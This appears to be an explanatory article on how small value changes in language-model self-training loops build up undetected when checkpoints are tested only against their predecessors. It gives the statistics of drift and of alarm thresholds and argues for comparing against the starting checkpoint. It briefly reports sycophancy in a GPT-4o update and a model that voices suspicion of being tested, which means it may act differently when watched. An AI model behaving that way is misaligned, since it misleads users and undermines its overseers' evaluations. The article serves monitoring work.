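# How small value changes add up when each self-training round is compared only with the one before

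## Self-training rounds and how their values are compared

In self-training, a language model supplies much of its own training data. The model writes answers, some procedure picks out the better ones, and training on those produces the next version of the model, which writes the next batch. In their overview of the field, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define the loop by two properties. It runs without continuing human annotation, and it repeats, with each round building on the results of earlier ones. They trace the interest in such loops to the scarcity and cost of expert-written data, and to the worry that a model learns less from human feedback once it performs about as well as the people giving it.

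A self-training round that improves a model's mathematics may also slightly change how the model treats a user who is wrong about something. Teams can test for such side effects by comparing each new version with the one just before it. Each comparison can show an acceptably small difference even as the differences add up to a large change over many rounds.

Suppose a model corrects users' false claims on 80% of a fixed set of test prompts, and each round of self-training lowers that rate by one percentage point. Nobody comparing a round only with the one before sees cause for alarm, because two runs of the same test on a few hundred prompts can easily differ by a point by chance. After 20 rounds, the model corrects only 60% of false claims, and the share it lets stand has doubled from 20% to 40%.

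### One round, step by step

A round is one cycle in which a model produces or selects training data and then trains on it. The model saved at the end of a round is a checkpoint, and checkpoint 0 is the model before the first round. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated this cycle on Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, after fine-tuning it on data drawn from human-written examples.

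1. Generate: the current model wrote four candidate answers to each prompt in a newly made set.
2. Select or rank: the same model graded every candidate from 0 to 5, three times over, and the researchers averaged the grades. The best and worst candidates for a prompt became a pair, unless their grades tied.
3. Train: 3,964 such pairs produced the next model.
4. Measure: GPT-4 compared the new model's answers with those of other models on 256 test prompts.
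5. Repeat: the new model took over the writing and grading, and 6,942 new pairs went into the model after it.

The grader can be an automatic check for correctness rather than the model itself. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used such a check on answers to mathematics and programming problems, and trained only on the answers that passed.

Two training methods recur in these loops. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each example answer more probable given its prompt. When the examples are selected from the model's own answers, SFT makes the model more likely to produce answers like the selected ones.

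Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs. For a prompt x it takes a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under a frozen reference model. DPO then pushes up the margin

β [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ].

The preferred answer has to become more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the reference model. A larger value of the constant β keeps the trained model closer to that reference.

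According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), repeated DPO typically uses the model from the last round as the reference for the next, so a bias that enters in one round passes into the training objective of the following one. In round 12, the reference term holds the model near checkpoint 11 but doesn't pull it directly towards checkpoint 0. The term therefore directly limits only the change since the previous round, which is also the only change that a test against the predecessor measures.

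### Continuing from the last checkpoint or restarting from the first

Loops also differ in which weights each round starts from. A continuing loop starts from the last checkpoint. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), for example, after the initial fine-tuning, model n is model n−1 trained further on preference pairs that model n−1 generated. A restarting loop trains the original model on the newest data each time, so only data passes from round to round.

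Singh and colleagues restarted each round from the base model to "minimize drift" from it. They reported that this performed about as well on the training task as continuing from the previous round's model, and much better on related held-out tasks.

Other results on task performance point both ways. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Diving into Self-Evolving Training for Multimodal Reasoning*, compared the two designs on a model that answers questions about images. Restarting scored 55.1% on MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, and continuing scored 55.7%. Their best variant, which also carried over the training algorithm's internal state between rounds, scored 57.2%. Restarting did better on personalised writing. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found that a model trained from an already fine-tuned checkpoint reached on average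 96% of the performance of one trained from the base model. These gaps are modest, and both designs remain in use.

Restarting each round from the original model resets the weights, but value changes can still carry over through the training data. If checkpoint 5 corrects users less often than checkpoint 0 did, the original model will learn from answers with fewer corrections in round 6. *Break Step* (2026) compared continuing and restarting chains on a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, and found that measures of phrase diversity and of the text's predictability had moved about equally far in both after three generations. Values may behave differently from these properties of text. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found that, with DPO, personality traits grew reliably in continuing chains and hardly at all in restarting ones.

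### From answers to a value score

To follow a value through such a loop, a team needs to score it at every checkpoint. In the example of the false claims, the team writes a fixed list of prompts in which a user asserts something untrue, samples answers from the checkpoint, and has a judge (a person or another language model) mark whether each answer corrects the claim. The value score v_t is the share of answers from checkpoint t that do.

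*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate score for positions on contested topics. The researchers sampled five answers to each of 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and a check of 100 answers by hand found its classifications consistent with human judgement. The researchers averaged the probabilities GPT-4o gave each label over answers and questions, which produced three scores per topic. The change in a value is the difference in these scores between two checkpoints. It can be calculated between any two, and the researchers compared the start and end of whole training phases. When Llama-3-3B, a small open model, went through SFT on a collection of real chatbot conversations, its neutral score on immigration rose by 0.38.

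Scores like these are rough. Roe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate traits such as sycophancy from 1 to 100, using only 12 questions per trait, and they describe the exercise as subjective and noisy. To avoid counting variation between runs, they treated a trait as amplified only if it rose at least 15 points above the model at the start of the chain. A one-point rise would fall below that threshold, but twenty such rises would add up to 20 points and exceed it.

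A value score also measures expressed behaviour, which may differ from whatever values the model has. Bhatia and colleagues treat values as hidden variables and the position taken in an answer as their visible sign. That sign can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary published on LessWrong, Anthropic found that this model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than recent predecessors had, although data from one automated auditing tool suggested the opposite. A fall from 80% to 60% therefore shows that the answers to those prompts changed, but not what changed within the model. Similarly, an unchanged score would not prove that the model's values had stayed the same.

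### Why the per-round changes add up to the total

The per-round change is d_t = v_t − v_(t−1), the difference between a checkpoint and its predecessor. The total change after n rounds is D_n = v_n − v_0. Adding up the per-round changes gives

d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n = (v_1 − v_0) + (v_2 − v_1) + … + (v_n − v_(n−1)) = v_n − v_0 = D_n.

When the changes between rounds are added together, every score between the first and the last cancels out, leaving the last score minus the first. For example, changes of +3, −5 and +1 leave the model one point below its start, just as a single change of −1 would. The sum is exact whatever path the scores take, though how fast the total grows depends on whether the changes tend to share a direction.

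| After round | Value score v_t | Change from predecessor d_t | Change from checkpoint 0, D_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 75% | −1 | −5 |
| 10 | 70% | −1 | −10 |
| 15 | 65% | −1 | −15 |
| 20 | 60% | −1 | −20 |

Adding all twenty differences would give the total change of −20. That information is lost when the team judges each difference of −1 on its own, finds it harmless, records a pass and discards the number. The twenty recorded passes would be the same whether the model had lost 20 points or not changed at all.

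The changes from each round add up exactly to the total change only if each checkpoint has one stored score, used both as the end of its own round and as the start of the next. Suppose checkpoint 6 scores 74 and checkpoint 7 scores 73, a change of −1. For the next round, the team tests checkpoint 7 again and it scores 74. Checkpoint 8 scores 72, so the recorded change is −2. The two changes add up to −3, but checkpoint 8 scores only two points lower than checkpoint 6. The extra point comes from the difference between checkpoint 7's two scores. Changing the judge or the list of prompts partway through the chain creates the same kind of discrepancy, possibly a much larger one.

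The arithmetic also requires someone to score the behaviour being tracked. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several candidate changes that had each looked beneficial but that, by the company's early assessment, may together have tipped the model into sycophancy. None of OpenAI's deployment tests tracked sycophancy specifically. The parallel with self-training is partial, because these changes went into a single update, where changes can interact and their joint effect need not equal the sum of their separate effects. In successive rounds, each d_t already includes any interaction with earlier changes, so the total is easier to recover if the scores exist.

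### Why teams compare with the predecessor

Comparison with the predecessor has real advantages. It isolates the effect of the latest change. Checkpoints 11 and 12 of a continuing loop differ by one round of training, so if corrections of false claims dropped from 69% to 60% between them, the team would know to look at the data and settings of round 12, and could undo that round alone. The same drop, seen only as a distance from checkpoint 0, would leave twelve rounds under suspicion. (In a restarting loop the inference is a little different, since both checkpoints descend directly from checkpoint 0 and differ in the data that each received.)

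Comparing each round with the one before also takes little extra work, because the predecessor's scores are already on file and the model itself is still available if the team wants a direct contest. Yuan and colleagues used the method even within a training run. To decide when to stop, they saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had another model compare its answers with those from the previous checkpoint. For their main results, they also used a fixed baseline, a model fine-tuned only on human-written examples. Their last model beat its predecessor in 47.7% of comparisons and lost 12.5%, and it beat the baseline in 62.5% and lost 9.8%. These figures measure how well the models follow instructions, and win rates do not add up as differences in scores do. Still, the baseline contest required only another set of comparisons on the same 256 prompts.

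The predecessor has also been through review and often months of use, so when developers decide whether to release an update, they sensibly ask whether it is worse than the model people now rely on. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanied the model in February 2026, Anthropic judged the overall rate of misaligned behaviour to be comparably low to that of "its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5", while noting some increases. For Claude Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic compared the results of an automated behavioural audit with those of three other recent models.

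An accepted predecessor is a good reference point only to the extent that the decision to accept it was sound. In the example, the team accepted checkpoint 19 because it resembled checkpoint 18, and checkpoint 18 because it resembled checkpoint 17. This chain of comparisons goes back to checkpoint 0, at 80%, and the team never decided that 61% was good enough.

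## How small changes add up: random wandering and steady drift

In the example of the false claims, every round lowered the correction rate by exactly one point. A real loop would be less regular. The rate might fall by two points, rise by one and then fall by half a point, because each round trains on a different batch of answers. A simple model splits every per-round change into a part that recurs and a part that doesn't:

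d_t = μ + ε_t.

Here μ is the average change per round, and ε_t is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For now, we assume the noise is independent between rounds. Both μ and ε_t represent real changes in the model's behaviour, and any error in measuring the score is additional.

Palaeontologists use the same model for traits such as body size in a series of fossils. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) treats the average step and the variance of the steps as independent. Small steps that consistently favour one direction move a trait much further from its starting point than large steps that cancel out.

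### The average and the spread of the total

The total change after n rounds is the sum of n such changes:

D_n = nμ + (ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_n).

The noise terms average zero, so the total has mean nμ. Its variance is the average square of the sum in brackets. Squaring that sum gives n squared terms, each with an average of σ², and a cross term 2ε_iε_j for every pair of rounds. If the noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in another, the cross terms average zero. The total then has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n.

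Random wandering grows with the square root of the number of rounds because some rounds undo part of what others did, so it takes four times as many rounds to wander twice as far. The changes in steady drift don't cancel this way, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

| Rounds | Drift only (μ = 1 point, σ = 0) | Noise only (μ = 0, σ = 1 point) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 points | about 2.2 points |
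| 20 | 20 points | about 4.5 points |
| 50 | 50 points | about 7.1 points |

The table's noise figures are standard deviations. If the noise follows a bell curve, about a third of chains end further from their starting score than the listed figure, and about one in twenty ends more than twice that distance away.

With μ = 0, the path is a random walk. The name comes from a 1905 exchange between Pearson and Rayleigh in *Nature*. According to *Mean square displacement for a discrete centroid model of cell motion*, they concluded that a drunken walker is most likely to be somewhere near his starting point. The distances in the table still grow because, although the start remains the most likely single place, the probability spreads over an ever wider range around it.

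*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes repeated training on a model's own samples as a random walk of this kind, in which larger samples produce smaller steps. Even with no drift, steps of σ = 3 points typically leave a chain of 50 rounds about 21 points from checkpoint 0, which could be as serious as the steady loss in the example.

### When drift overtakes wandering

Most chains would combine the two. Drift matches the typical wandering when nμ = σ√n (taking μ as positive). Dividing both sides by μ√n and squaring gives the crossover:

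n = (σ/μ)².

Suppose each round adds 0.2 points of drift and random noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 point. After 4 rounds, drift has contributed 0.8 points and wandering typically 2. The two are equal at 5 points after 25 rounds, and after 100 rounds drift has contributed 20 points and wandering about 10. The number of rounds until they are equal is (σ/drift)², so halving the drift to 0.1 points raises it from 25 to 100.

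A drift of this size is invisible in any one step. With bell-curve noise, about 58% of rounds move with the drift and 42% move against it. Over 25 rounds, that is 14 or 15 moves with the drift, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from a fair coin. Ben‐Dor and Barkai point out generally that a weak but persistent push that looks like noise at a fine scale shows up as a trend at a coarser one. Here, comparing only every twenty-fifth checkpoint would reduce the share of moves against the drift from 42% to 16%.

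That 16% also means the total can still point the wrong way at the crossover. In *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, Ergon (2026) simulated series of 1,000 steps with an average step of 0.1. When the variance of the steps was also 0.1, the crossover came after 10 steps, and the series climbed in a nearly straight line to about 100. With a variance of 10, the crossover was at 10/0.1² = 1,000 steps, the length of the series. Ergon shows two runs with these settings that both look like clear trends but go in opposite directions, although the underlying drift was the same.

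Applying the formula to real scores requires estimating σ, which can be harder than estimating μ. When Ergon added measurement errors of the size found in real fossil data, the estimated average step was still close to its true value over 1,000 runs. But in about 40% of those runs, the estimated variance of the steps was negative, which is impossible for a variance.

### Steps that resemble the last one

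The square-root rule depends on unrelated noise. Suppose instead that an unusually large fall in one round makes another large fall more likely in the next. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in neighbouring rounds, and let it fade to ρ² for rounds two apart, ρ³ for rounds three apart, and so on. The cross terms no longer average zero. Over a long chain, each round adds to the variance of the total

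σ²(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …) = σ²(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the long-run variance triples and the typical distance grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Over 20 rounds with σ = 1, the typical distance is about 7.5 points rather than 4.5. The crossover in the earlier example moves from 25 rounds to roughly 75, so correlated noise looks more like drift and real drift takes longer to detect. Negative correlation has the opposite effect, and ρ = −0.5 cuts the variance to a third.

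The distance still grows with √n, but from a larger base. In the limiting case, where the same random push recurs in every round, the distance grows in proportion to n. This is close to what happened to certain phrases in *Break Step* when the text generator reused its random draws.

The same reasoning applies to changes with many dimensions, such as changes in a network's internal activity. According to *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026), the total change grows in proportion to the number of updates when they point the same way, and with the square root of that number when they are at right angles, while opposing updates cancel. Wu trained a language model on seven tasks in succession, each on the word forms of a different language. After each task, Wu measured how far the model's internal activations on a fixed set of mathematics problems had moved.

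In one version, Wu kept training a single set of added weights throughout. If the changes had been unrelated, their measured sizes would have produced a total shift of about 130% of the activations' original size. The actual shift was 97%. In another version, Wu trained only a lookup table attached to the network, and the corresponding figures were 69% and 26%, so later tasks reversed most of what one task changed. These are single training runs on outside data, and activations aren't values, so the cancellation may not carry over to self-training. But the experiment shows that the cross terms can be large enough to make the square-root rule a poor guide.

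### A pull back, or towards a new level

So far the size of a step hasn't depended on where the score already is. Under mean reversion it does, because something pulls the score back towards a fixed level. Let x_t be the score's deviation from that level, and let each round keep a fraction φ of the last deviation and add new noise:

x_t = φx_(t−1) + ε_t, with φ between 0 and 1.

The spread stops growing once the pull removes as much variance in each round as the noise adds. The variance V at that point satisfies V = φ²V + σ², so V = σ²/(1 − φ²) and the standard deviation is σ/√(1 − φ²). With φ = 0.9 and σ = 1 point, the standard deviation is about 2.3 points, whether the chain runs for 50 rounds or 500. A random walk without the pull would have a standard deviation of 7.1 points after 50 rounds. After 5 rounds, though, the two are hard to distinguish, because the standard deviation is 1.9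 points with the pull and 2.2 without it.

*An integrated path for spatial capture–recapture and animal movement modeling* uses this equation for an animal drawn towards a particular place. When the attraction is zero (φ = 1), the animal wanders freely.

A restarting loop would show the same pattern if training the original model on the answers of checkpoint t−1 reproduced only a fraction φ of that checkpoint's difference from checkpoint 0. Roe and colleagues found that personality traits hardly grew in restarting DPO chains, which would fit a small φ but could have other explanations.

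A pull toward the old level doesn't cancel a steady drift. If every round adds a drift μ, the score settles where the two balance, at a distance of μ/(1 − φ) from its old level. For example, if a correction rate starts at 80%, with φ = 0.8 and a drift of −4 points a round, it settles 20 points lower, at 60%. Without noise, the first five changes are −4, −3.2, −2.6, −2.0 and −1.6, which bring the rate down to about 67%. It reaches 62% after 10 rounds and 60% after 20.

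A steady loss of one point per round also ends at 60% after 20 rounds, but a loss that slows over time can be misread in different ways. Anyone who projected its first five rounds forward would expect a fall of 54 points by round 20, but the actual fall is 20. Anyone who first looked at round 15 would see a change of less than 0.2 points and might correctly call the model stable, without knowing that it had already fallen almost 20 points.

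This pattern was very abrupt with Wu's lookup table. The activations had shifted by 25% after the first task and stayed between 21% and 26% through the other six. With the shared set of added weights, the shift grew from 46% after the first task to 97% after the seventh.

### Growth in proportion to what is already there

A behaviour may also spread faster the more common it becomes, for instance if the model's own examples of it go into the next round's training data. Suppose a model gives some kind of bad answer on 2% of prompts, and that share grows by a tenth of itself each round. After n rounds the share is 2% × 1.1ⁿ, or about 13% after 20 rounds.

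The first step is 0.2 percentage points, or less than one additional bad answer on a test of 300 prompts. The twentieth step is 1.2 points, six times as large, although the rate of growth hasn't changed. Projecting the first step in a straight line would give 6% after 20 rounds, less than half the true figure.

Under this rule, the share would pass 100% in round 42, so growth must slow at some point, probably well before then. If the behaviour spreads by replacing answers that don't yet show it, fewer of those answers remain as it becomes common. A standard way to account for this is to multiply each round's growth by the share of answers still unaffected. If b is the affected share, the growth in a round becomes 0.1 × b × (1 − b).

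| After round | Growth by a tenth each round | Growth that slows as unaffected answers run out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 13% | 12% |
| 40 | 91% | 50% |

The two columns barely differ over the first 20 rounds, so you can't tell from early data where the growth will begin to slow. In the slowing version, the steps peak at 2.5 points when half the answers are affected, then shrink.

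Proportional changes are easier to summarise as ratios. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), an experiment on repeated self-training, tracks a model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words. The paper reports the geometric mean of the ratio of each round's entropy to the previous round's, so 1 means no narrowing overall. A model that kept 90% of its entropy in every round would have 66% left after four rounds, compared with 60% if it lost ten percentage points each time.

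### What the patterns look like in a list of changes

A team that has stored its per-round changes could look for the following.

| Pattern | The list of per-round changes |
|---|---|
| Random walk | Rises and falls in no order; their average shrinks towards zero as the list grows |
| Steady drift | Rises and falls in no order; their average settles at μ |
| Positively correlated steps | Stretches of mostly falls, then stretches of mostly rises |
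| Mean reversion | After a rise, a fall is slightly more likely; the changes nearly cancel over a long list |
| Pull towards a new level | Large changes in one direction at first, then small ones in both |
| Proportional growth | Changes in one direction that begin near zero and get larger, then shrink once the behaviour is common |

These descriptions hold for long lists with modest noise. In a list of five or ten, most of the differences are too small to see. A random walk produces five changes in the same direction about 6% of the time, though most people would take such a run for a trend. With a drift of one fifth of the noise, the figure is about 8%, so the run is very little help in telling the two apart. Mean reversion is just as hard to spot, because even with φ = 0.9 the correlation between one change and the next is only −0.05 once the spread has settled.

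Plotting the scores instead of the changes can be even more misleading, because random walks can look like steady drift. About one unbiased chain in four stays on the same side of its starting score throughout its first 20 rounds. *Speciation and Extinction Drive the Appearance of Directional Range Size Evolution* (Pigot, Owens and Orme, 2012) similarly observes that apparent trends in the areas species occupy can arise from models with no trend in them.

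The problem grows with the number of behaviours tracked. *Break Step* notes that the largest of many random walks drifts upwards even though none of them has a preferred direction. If a team tracked 50 unrelated behaviours for 20 rounds, each with no drift and σ = 1 point per round, the largest rise would average about 10 points. Someone who picked out that behaviour afterwards and plotted it would see what looked like convincing evidence of drift.

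Palaeontologists fit competing models to the whole fossil series rather than judge by eye. *Cope's Rule in a modular organism*, for example, compares a directional walk, an unbiased walk, movement towards an optimum and two forms of standing still. The result still depends on the method. Hunt (2007) fitted three such models to over 250 fossil series in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*. Directional change was the best-supported model in 5% of them, and Ben‐Dor and Barkai report that more sensitive methods raise the figure to 13%. We can't infer from fossils how common drift is in self-training, but these results suggest that a less sensitive method will miss some of it.

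Self-training experiments also tend to be too short to distinguish a small drift from random wandering. Some of the chains in *Break Step* ran for eight rounds, over which a drift of 0.2σ per round would add up to 1.6σ, compared with typical wandering of 2.8σ. Repeating the loop from checkpoint 0 with fresh random draws would help, because the chains would wander independently but share any drift. Averaging ten such chains would reduce the typical wandering to 0.9σ and leave the drift at 1.6σ.

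## How an alarm threshold for each round becomes undetected total change

A team that compares neighbouring checkpoints needs a rule for when to stop and investigate. The simplest rule is an alarm threshold, τ. A round triggers an alarm if its measured change reaches τ in either direction, and passes otherwise.

Suppose first that the team can measure value scores exactly and sets τ at 2 points. Every passing change is then smaller than 2 points, so the total after n passing rounds satisfies

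|D_n| ≤ |d_1| + |d_2| + … + |d_n| < nτ.

Over 20 rounds the limit is 40 points. A correction rate that starts at 80% could fall almost to 40% without a single alarm.

Steady drift can come near that limit, though random changes would hardly ever do so. The threshold restricts the size of each change but not its direction, so all twenty changes can go the same way.

Under this bound, keeping the total change within 5 points over 20 rounds would require a τ of 5/20, or 0.25 points. For a loop with no planned end, no fixed threshold above zero is strict enough, because enough passing rounds can always add up to more than the team would accept.

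### What one comparison can detect

Real scores come from samples, so a quarter-point threshold would mostly react to luck. Suppose the team draws 1,000 new prompts for each checkpoint, independently of the earlier ones, and the checkpoint corrects about 80% of the false claims. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats such prompts as a random draw from a much larger set of possible prompts. The standard error of the score, which is its typical error from the luck of the draw, is then

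√(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 1.26 percentage points,

where p is the score and N the number of prompts. A change between two checkpoints contains the errors of both scores. Their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is s = √(1.26² + 1.26²), or about 1.8 points.

For simplicity, the calculations below hold s fixed at this value. In practice, s would grow to about 2.2 points as the score fell towards 60%, so the figures make the later rounds look slightly better than they would be.

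The usual 5% two-sided test puts the threshold at 1.96s, or about 3.5 points. If nothing has changed, the measured difference reaches that size in 5% of comparisons, half of them apparent falls and half apparent rises.

Power is the probability that a test flags a real change of a given size. The test has about 50% power to detect a real fall of 3.5 points, the alarm threshold, because measurement error is as likely to make the measured fall smaller as larger. For 80% power, the conventional target, the real fall must be (1.96 + 0.84)s, or about 5 points. A real fall of 1 point crosses the threshold only if error adds at least 2.5 points to the measured fall, which happens about 8% of the time.

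Evaluations of this size or smaller are common. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) examined methods for choosing which video frames to give a model. With 200 questions, the smallest difference that could be reliably detected ranged from 8.3 to 10.4 points across four comparisons, while the gains reported in the literature are 1 to 5 points. According to the paper, tests can still detect smaller effects but miss them more often.

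To find out how many prompts a change of size δ requires, we can turn the power formula around:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ².

For a change of 1 point (δ = 0.01), this gives about 25,000 prompts per checkpoint. The number is proportional to 1/δ², so a half-point change would take 100,000. Miller's advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions comes from an example of detecting a 3-point difference under more favourable assumptions about the variance.

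Official guidance now includes this kind of planning. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, tells evaluators that the number of test items affects statistical power, which a power analysis can assess. The guide builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for comment. The network's guide does not cover propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Value scores are in that category, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

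### Twenty chances of a false alarm

An alarm at some point in 20 rounds does not reliably reveal a 1-point fall per round, because chains without drift often raise one too. With the 1-point fall, each round has an 8% chance of raising an alarm for a fall, so the chance of at least one in 20 rounds is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. Without drift, the chance of a false alarm for a fall is 2.5% per round, so at least one occurs in 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, of 20-round runs. Including false alarms for rises increases that 40% to 64%.

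At least one alarm for a fall during the 20 rounds is therefore only about twice as likely with the drift as without it. If a team had put the probability of drift at 50% beforehand, one or more such alarms would raise it to about 67%.

The same problem arises wherever people make many comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) considers four equally good models, which form six pairs. At the 5% level, six independent tests would produce at least one false positive up to 26% of the time. The figure in the paper's simulation was 19%, because the comparisons share models and so aren't independent. The problem also arises when people check results repeatedly as they come in. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times during each run. Depending on the test, 30% or 51% of runs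 produced a false statement at some point, compared with under 4% for a single planned check.

The standard way to limit false alarms across many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *You've Changed* (2025) uses it to test whether a language model has changed. With 20 rounds, each test uses a level of 0.25% instead of 5%, and the threshold rises from 1.96s to 3.02s, or about 5.4 points. The chance of any false alarm across all 20 rounds is then at most 5%.

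The correction also makes the drift harder to detect. A 1-point fall now crosses the threshold in only 0.7% of rounds. If we treat the rounds as independent, the probability that a steady fall of 1 point per round triggers no alarm in 20 rounds is 0.993²⁰, or about 87%. After those 20 rounds, the score has fallen from 80% to 60%.

The rounds are not quite independent if the team stores one score per checkpoint and uses it in two comparisons. A checkpoint that scores too low by chance exaggerates the drop from the previous checkpoint and understates the drop to the next one. This makes little difference here, because even with dependent rounds, the chance of any alarm in a chain can't exceed the sum of the 20 separate chances, which is about 14%. At least 86% of chains would still pass.

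Slow drift lowers the score more than fast drift does before this test detects it. For a fixed threshold of 5.4 points, the table shows how far the score would fall, on average, by the first alarm.

| Steady fall per round | Chance of an alarm in each round | Average wait for the first alarm | Total fall by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.7% | about 146 rounds | more than the entire score |
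| 2 points | 2.8% | about 35 rounds | about 70 points |
| 3 points | 8.9% | about 11 rounds | about 34 points |
| 4 points | 22% | about 5 rounds | about 19 points |
| 5 points | 41% | 2 or 3 rounds | about 12 points |

The test works well for the sudden changes in the bottom row. With exact measurement and τ = 5.4, falls of 5 points would always pass, so measurement error helps the test catch steps just below the threshold, though it hardly helps with steps far below it.

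The threshold rises with the number of tests. A team that tracked 50 behaviours over 20 rounds would run 1,000 tests, and the Bonferroni threshold would be about 7.3 points. If the loop has no planned end, the team has no final number of tests to divide 0.05 by. One solution is to give round t a significance level of 0.05/(t(t + 1)), because these levels never add up to more than 0.05. The threshold then rises from 4 points in round 1 to 6.9 in round 20, so the test becomes less sensitive as the chain gets longer.

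### The same test against checkpoint 0

Now suppose the team keeps the corrected 5.4-point threshold and the 1,000 prompts per checkpoint, but compares every new checkpoint with checkpoint 0. The two tests are the same in round 1, but after that the change being tested grows by a point each round while s stays the same. The chance of an alarm is 9% in round 3, 41% in round 5 and 81% in round 7. The corrected test reaches 80% power at (3.02 + 0.84)s, or about 7 points. By round 10, comparison with checkpoint 0 would almost certainly have raised an alarm, while the first ten comparisons with the previous checkpoint would have had about a 7% chance of raising any.

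A change 20 times as big also takes 1/400 as many prompts to detect, so comparing checkpoint 20 with checkpoint 0 would have 80% power with about 63 prompts rather than 25,000, or closer to 80 prompts after allowing for the larger variance at 60%. This comparison is the simplest way to use more than one round at a time, and methods that pool the whole series can do better.

### Asking both checkpoints the same questions

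So far each checkpoint has had its own prompts, which wastes information. Some false claims are easier to spot than others, and a checkpoint that happens to get many easy ones will score too high. If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, this luck affects both scores and largely drops out of the difference. Miller gives the standard error for such a paired comparison as

s = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B),

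where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' results across prompts. When the two standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies s by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it to 0.9 points.

| | New prompts for each checkpoint | Same prompts, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the change, s | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |
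| Threshold for one test | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Change found with 80% power in one test | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| Threshold corrected for 20 tests | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |
| Chance that a steady 1-point fall raises an alarm in 20 rounds | 13% | 44% |
| Prompts needed to find a 1-point change with 80% power in one test | 25,000 | 6,300 |

Pairing makes the drift more than three times as likely to be caught within 20 rounds and requires no extra resources. Even so, the drift goes undetected through all 20 rounds in 56% of cases.

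A paired test depends on how many prompts change result between checkpoints. At a score of 80%, a correlation of 0.75 means that the two checkpoints disagree on about 8% of prompts. Out of 1,000 prompts, the later checkpoint might fail to correct 45 claims that the earlier one corrected, and correct 35 that the earlier one did not, for a net fall of 10 prompts, or 1 point. If each of these 80 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly a third of the time, so the test would not flag the fall.

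Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, built a test for degraded models that uses only the items on which two models disagree. They designed it for models that have been compressed to make them cheaper to run. They estimate that at a typical disagreement rate of 10%, ignoring the fact that both models answered the same items would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. In one experiment on Llama-3.1 8B, a drop of 0.79 points over several benchmarks was statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.00002. A team can therefore detect small changes between neighbouring rounds if it has enough items that both models have answered.

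Their test is also one-sided, so the whole 5% false-alarm rate applies to declines. In our example with separate prompts, this would lower the uncorrected threshold from 3.5 to 2.9 points and raise the chance of catching a 1-point fall from 8% to 14%. The chance of at least one false alarm for a fall in 20 rounds would rise from 40% to 64%.

Whether 0.75 is a realistic correlation depends on how alike the checkpoints are. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15, which corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.5. Neighbouring checkpoints should be more alike than unrelated models, so their correlation should be higher. Checkpoint 20 should be less correlated with checkpoint 0 than with checkpoint 19, so pairing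 helps less in a comparison with the start, but the change to be detected is much larger.

Random variation in the answers also lowers the correlation. A model that corrects a particular claim 70% of the time will sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In a paired comparison of two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, Wang found that the data noise on a programming test was only about a sixth of the prediction noise. In such cases, repeated answers to the same questions are almost as useful as new questions. If the same held in our example, answering each of the 1,000 prompts six or seven times would give about the precision of 6,300 prompts.

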